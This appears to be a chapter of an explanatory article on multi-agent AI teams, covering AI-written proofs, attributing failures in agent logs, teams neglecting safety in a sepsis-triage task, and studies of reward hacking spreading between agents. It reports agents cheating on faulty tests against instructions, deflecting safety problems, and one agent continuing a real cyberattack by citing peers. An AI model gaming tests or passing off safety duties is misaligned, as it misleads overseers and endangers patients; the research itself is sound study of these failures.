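The pair's results suggest that experts working with AI models could get close to the full problem without a network of 10,000 agents. The network may still have been useful, since the pair had worked for almost a year, while OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, and the version of Navier–Stokes that the pair said they had solved was easier. Both teams also relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so neither had to invent the approach from scratch.

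OpenAI's Euler result took nearly 100 agents 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Its Navier–Stokes run would have taken 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many, if all ten thousand agents worked for the full 88 hours. Navier–Stokes is harder because friction tends to smooth out the motion, but we can't tell how much of the extra effort was needed. OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of its model during the run, which may have mattered more than the number of agents. Nobody has reported a controlled comparison for this problem like the ones with shared folders.

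### Does anyone understand the whole proof?

Mathematicians understand the argument behind the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because it follows a route they have studied for 30 years, but reading the proof itself would take 150 days at one line a second, without sleep. Anthropic removed all the agents' comments from the published version because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. According to documentation that Anthropic quotes, the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics".

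Working on each piece separately also made the proof longer and harder to follow. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The November proof is a seventh as long, perhaps because agents could build on one another's files in a shared repository. But the stronger model and the material it started with may explain much of the difference.

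The August agents assembled a correct proof of several thousand theorems, but they did not always know which argument they had written. On the sixth day, about five hours after they had finished the part based on Barry Mazur's work, a human reviewer's remark prompted one agent to reread the statements. The agent found that they had followed an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper, not the one from 1978 that it thought mathematicians usually cite for this step.

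That agent could compare the proof with published ones, but a new proof has no earlier version, so people have to work out its main ideas from the text. Along with the Lean code, OpenAI released an ordinary write-up from which a reader can grasp the idea of the shrinking vortex without following every cancellation. Such write-ups vary in quality. Buckmaster described the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read", although Lean had verified their Euler result by 22 August. The two planned to spend longer on a more elegant version but published early after OpenAI heard about their progress.

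## Tracing a failure or a cheat through a team

Most agent work can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. If a team of agents searches the web and returns a wrong answer, someone has to read the run's log to find out why. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. It requires a log that people or other models can read, so it would be much harder for agents that pass each other caches instead of text.

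The step where an error appears may not be the one that caused it. Suppose a conference organiser asks a team how many extra chairs to hire for Saturday:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Asks how many guests are coming on Saturday and how many chairs the hall has |
| 2 | Bookings agent | Opens the booking list and reports 240 guests |
| 3 | Venue agent | Reports 150 chairs |
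| 4 | Costs agent | Works out that 90 extra chairs will cost £270 |
| 5 | Manager | Tells the organiser to hire 90 chairs for £270 |

The list has 240 names for the whole weekend but only 180 for Saturday, so the organiser needs 30 extra chairs, for £90. The wrong number of chairs first appears at step 4, although the costs agent subtracted correctly. The bookings agent made the mistake at step 2 by counting everyone on the list. Step 2 looks right until a reader compares it with the manager's request and the list. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCast* that the step that causes a failure can seem plausible until its effects appear later.

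An error can also start with the agent that receives a message. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team's answer repeated the mistake.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failed run into a successful one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusted to the correction. Correcting step 2 would fix the chair order, but so would correcting step 4, if the costs agent went back to the booking list. When several steps qualify, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest.

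### Can a model find the faulty step?

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. Teams that an algorithm put together for a particular question produced 126 of them, and Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, produced the other 58. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

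They then had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, or went through it one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are average scores over both kinds of team, with and without the right answer to the team's question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
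| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole run helped GPT-4o identify the responsible agent, since it could compare what each agent had done, but it found the exact step less often than random guessing would. Like the team, the judge needs the whole run to see how its parts relate, but models are worse at details in long texts.

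Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. On the shorter logs, without the right answer to the question, GPT-4o found the step 13.5 per cent of the time when it read the whole log. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found it 46.4 per cent of the time. In the paper's own method, one agent draws a graph of which steps reused which earlier results, and another works backwards through the graph, checking each link against the log. This method raised the figure to 55.2 per cent, and named the right agent 71.2 per cent of the time. On the longer Magentic-One logs, it found the right step only 29.3 per cent of the time.

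Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, also work backwards from the final answer, following hand-offs between agents and any numbers or phrases that recur. They tested this on 1,140 logs that averaged 156 steps. At best, they found the exact step 23.6 per cent of the time and came within five steps of it 36.2 per cent of the time. They used two fast, cheap models in these tests, so a stronger one might do better.

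Some higher scores are less informative. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent logs in Who&When Pro, a newer dataset made by planting errors in runs, because models already find nearly all of the errors in them. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be recognisable from a single step. In two of the dataset's systems, a simple classifier identified the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of runs by reading the reasoning at each step separately. The mistake in the chair order can only be found by comparing steps, which the classifier never did.

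In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on that system's logs scored nearly 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, without that training, started at 59 per cent and lost only 4 points.

Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs in which a single agent served a simulated customer, and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the job. In the vaccine case with the slow clock, no single step was to blame, because it was nobody's job to ask about the time zone. Other failures may have a decisive error that nobody can locate,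 as with the long arguments whose flaw neither debater could find.

### Problems that are nobody's job

In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported that a team can behave worse than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

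No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the choices of teams with those of a single agent running the same model. In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each part to a different coder.

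With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a stronger model doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another.

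Another model read the transcripts to see what the agents did about safety. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it missed patients. Teams that noticed were also less likely to fix the problem. Some agents wrote that someone else should fix it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

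On average across five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. The difference fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, although Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. For the news recommender, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

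They also tried several remedies. This table shows how many points each added to the safety score of an ordinary team:

| | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the recommender could both be due to chance. Only using a specification and a safety lead together helped reliably on both tasks, though it didn't fully close the gap on the recommender. A safety lead also helped Claude Opus 4.1 agents write more ethical consulting proposals.

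Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, whether the manager, a separate reviewer or another coder did the reviewing. Each reviewer checked one part of the program, and reviews failed even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed, perhaps because each of the eight agents could easily leave it to the others.

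The safety lead did one coder's job and was also allowed to change any file. This partly undoes the division of labour, because one agent again looks at the whole program. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in a different way. It may have made coders more cautious within their own parts, though it didn't lead to more testing.

All the teams ran Claude models, so other models may respond differently. Seeing the whole task also matters when deciding whether to do it, because a task can be harmful even if each part looks harmless.

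### How cheating spreads

Agents in those teams overlooked problems that they might have fixed alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that instead picked up a problem, reward hacking, from their teammates. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. If a program should add two numbers, for example, the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to be 5. A correct program fails this test, but an agent can cheat by writing a program that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. Vaid forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

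Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, that varied what agents could see, such as how many teammates had cheated, whether the system had accepted the cheat, and who had posted a warning. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted each submission. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. About 80 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

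When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

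Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4 per cent did. A single accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models in this comparison:

| Accepted cheats in the record | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

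Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study. Vaid cites other research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a sign that cheating is allowed and code that works, and both seem to encourage copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Permission was therefore part of the reason, but most agents still copied the cheat after being told that it was no longer accepted.

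Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

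Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments in which Vaid decided what each agent saw, because only the planted agent had been assigned to cheat. The spread also depended on the task, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

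Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent cheated if it showed that the system had.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside such experiments, in which an agent reasoned that it should continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification.

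In Vaid's teams, the first cheats came largely from a sentence in the instructions, which no agent had written. Failure attribution could be misleading in cases like these, because an investigator reading the log might blame the first agent to cheat. Correcting that agent would leave the sentence in place for the other agents.

### When reviewers influence one another

Many checks rely on several agents agreeing. This is why voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi run, where agents couldn't see one another's answers and made mostly independent mistakes. Suppose a team accepts a program if three agents write programs that give the same results, and each has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, as Vaid's agents did alone. If they cheat independently, all three will do so about once in 2,900 cases. Now suppose the second and third can see an accepted cheat whenever the first has cheated, and each then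 has a 94 per cent chance of cheating as well. All three will cheat about once in 16 cases:

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.062

The team would see the same unanimous result either way. Reviewers may be less easily influenced than the agents Vaid studied, since Vaid measured how often agents cheated, not how often they approved cheats. One AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which suggests that an agent with the separate job of judging code can do it well. But adding more reviewers may help little if they can read earlier verdicts, or if each expects another to test the whole program.

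As a precaution, reviewers can give their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, though Vaid leaves that for future research. But teammates might then repeat them, and Park and colleagues put a list of failed ideas in their shared folder to prevent such repetition. A team could perhaps record that an approach broke the rules without showing the code, but some agents might be able to copy the approach from a description alone.
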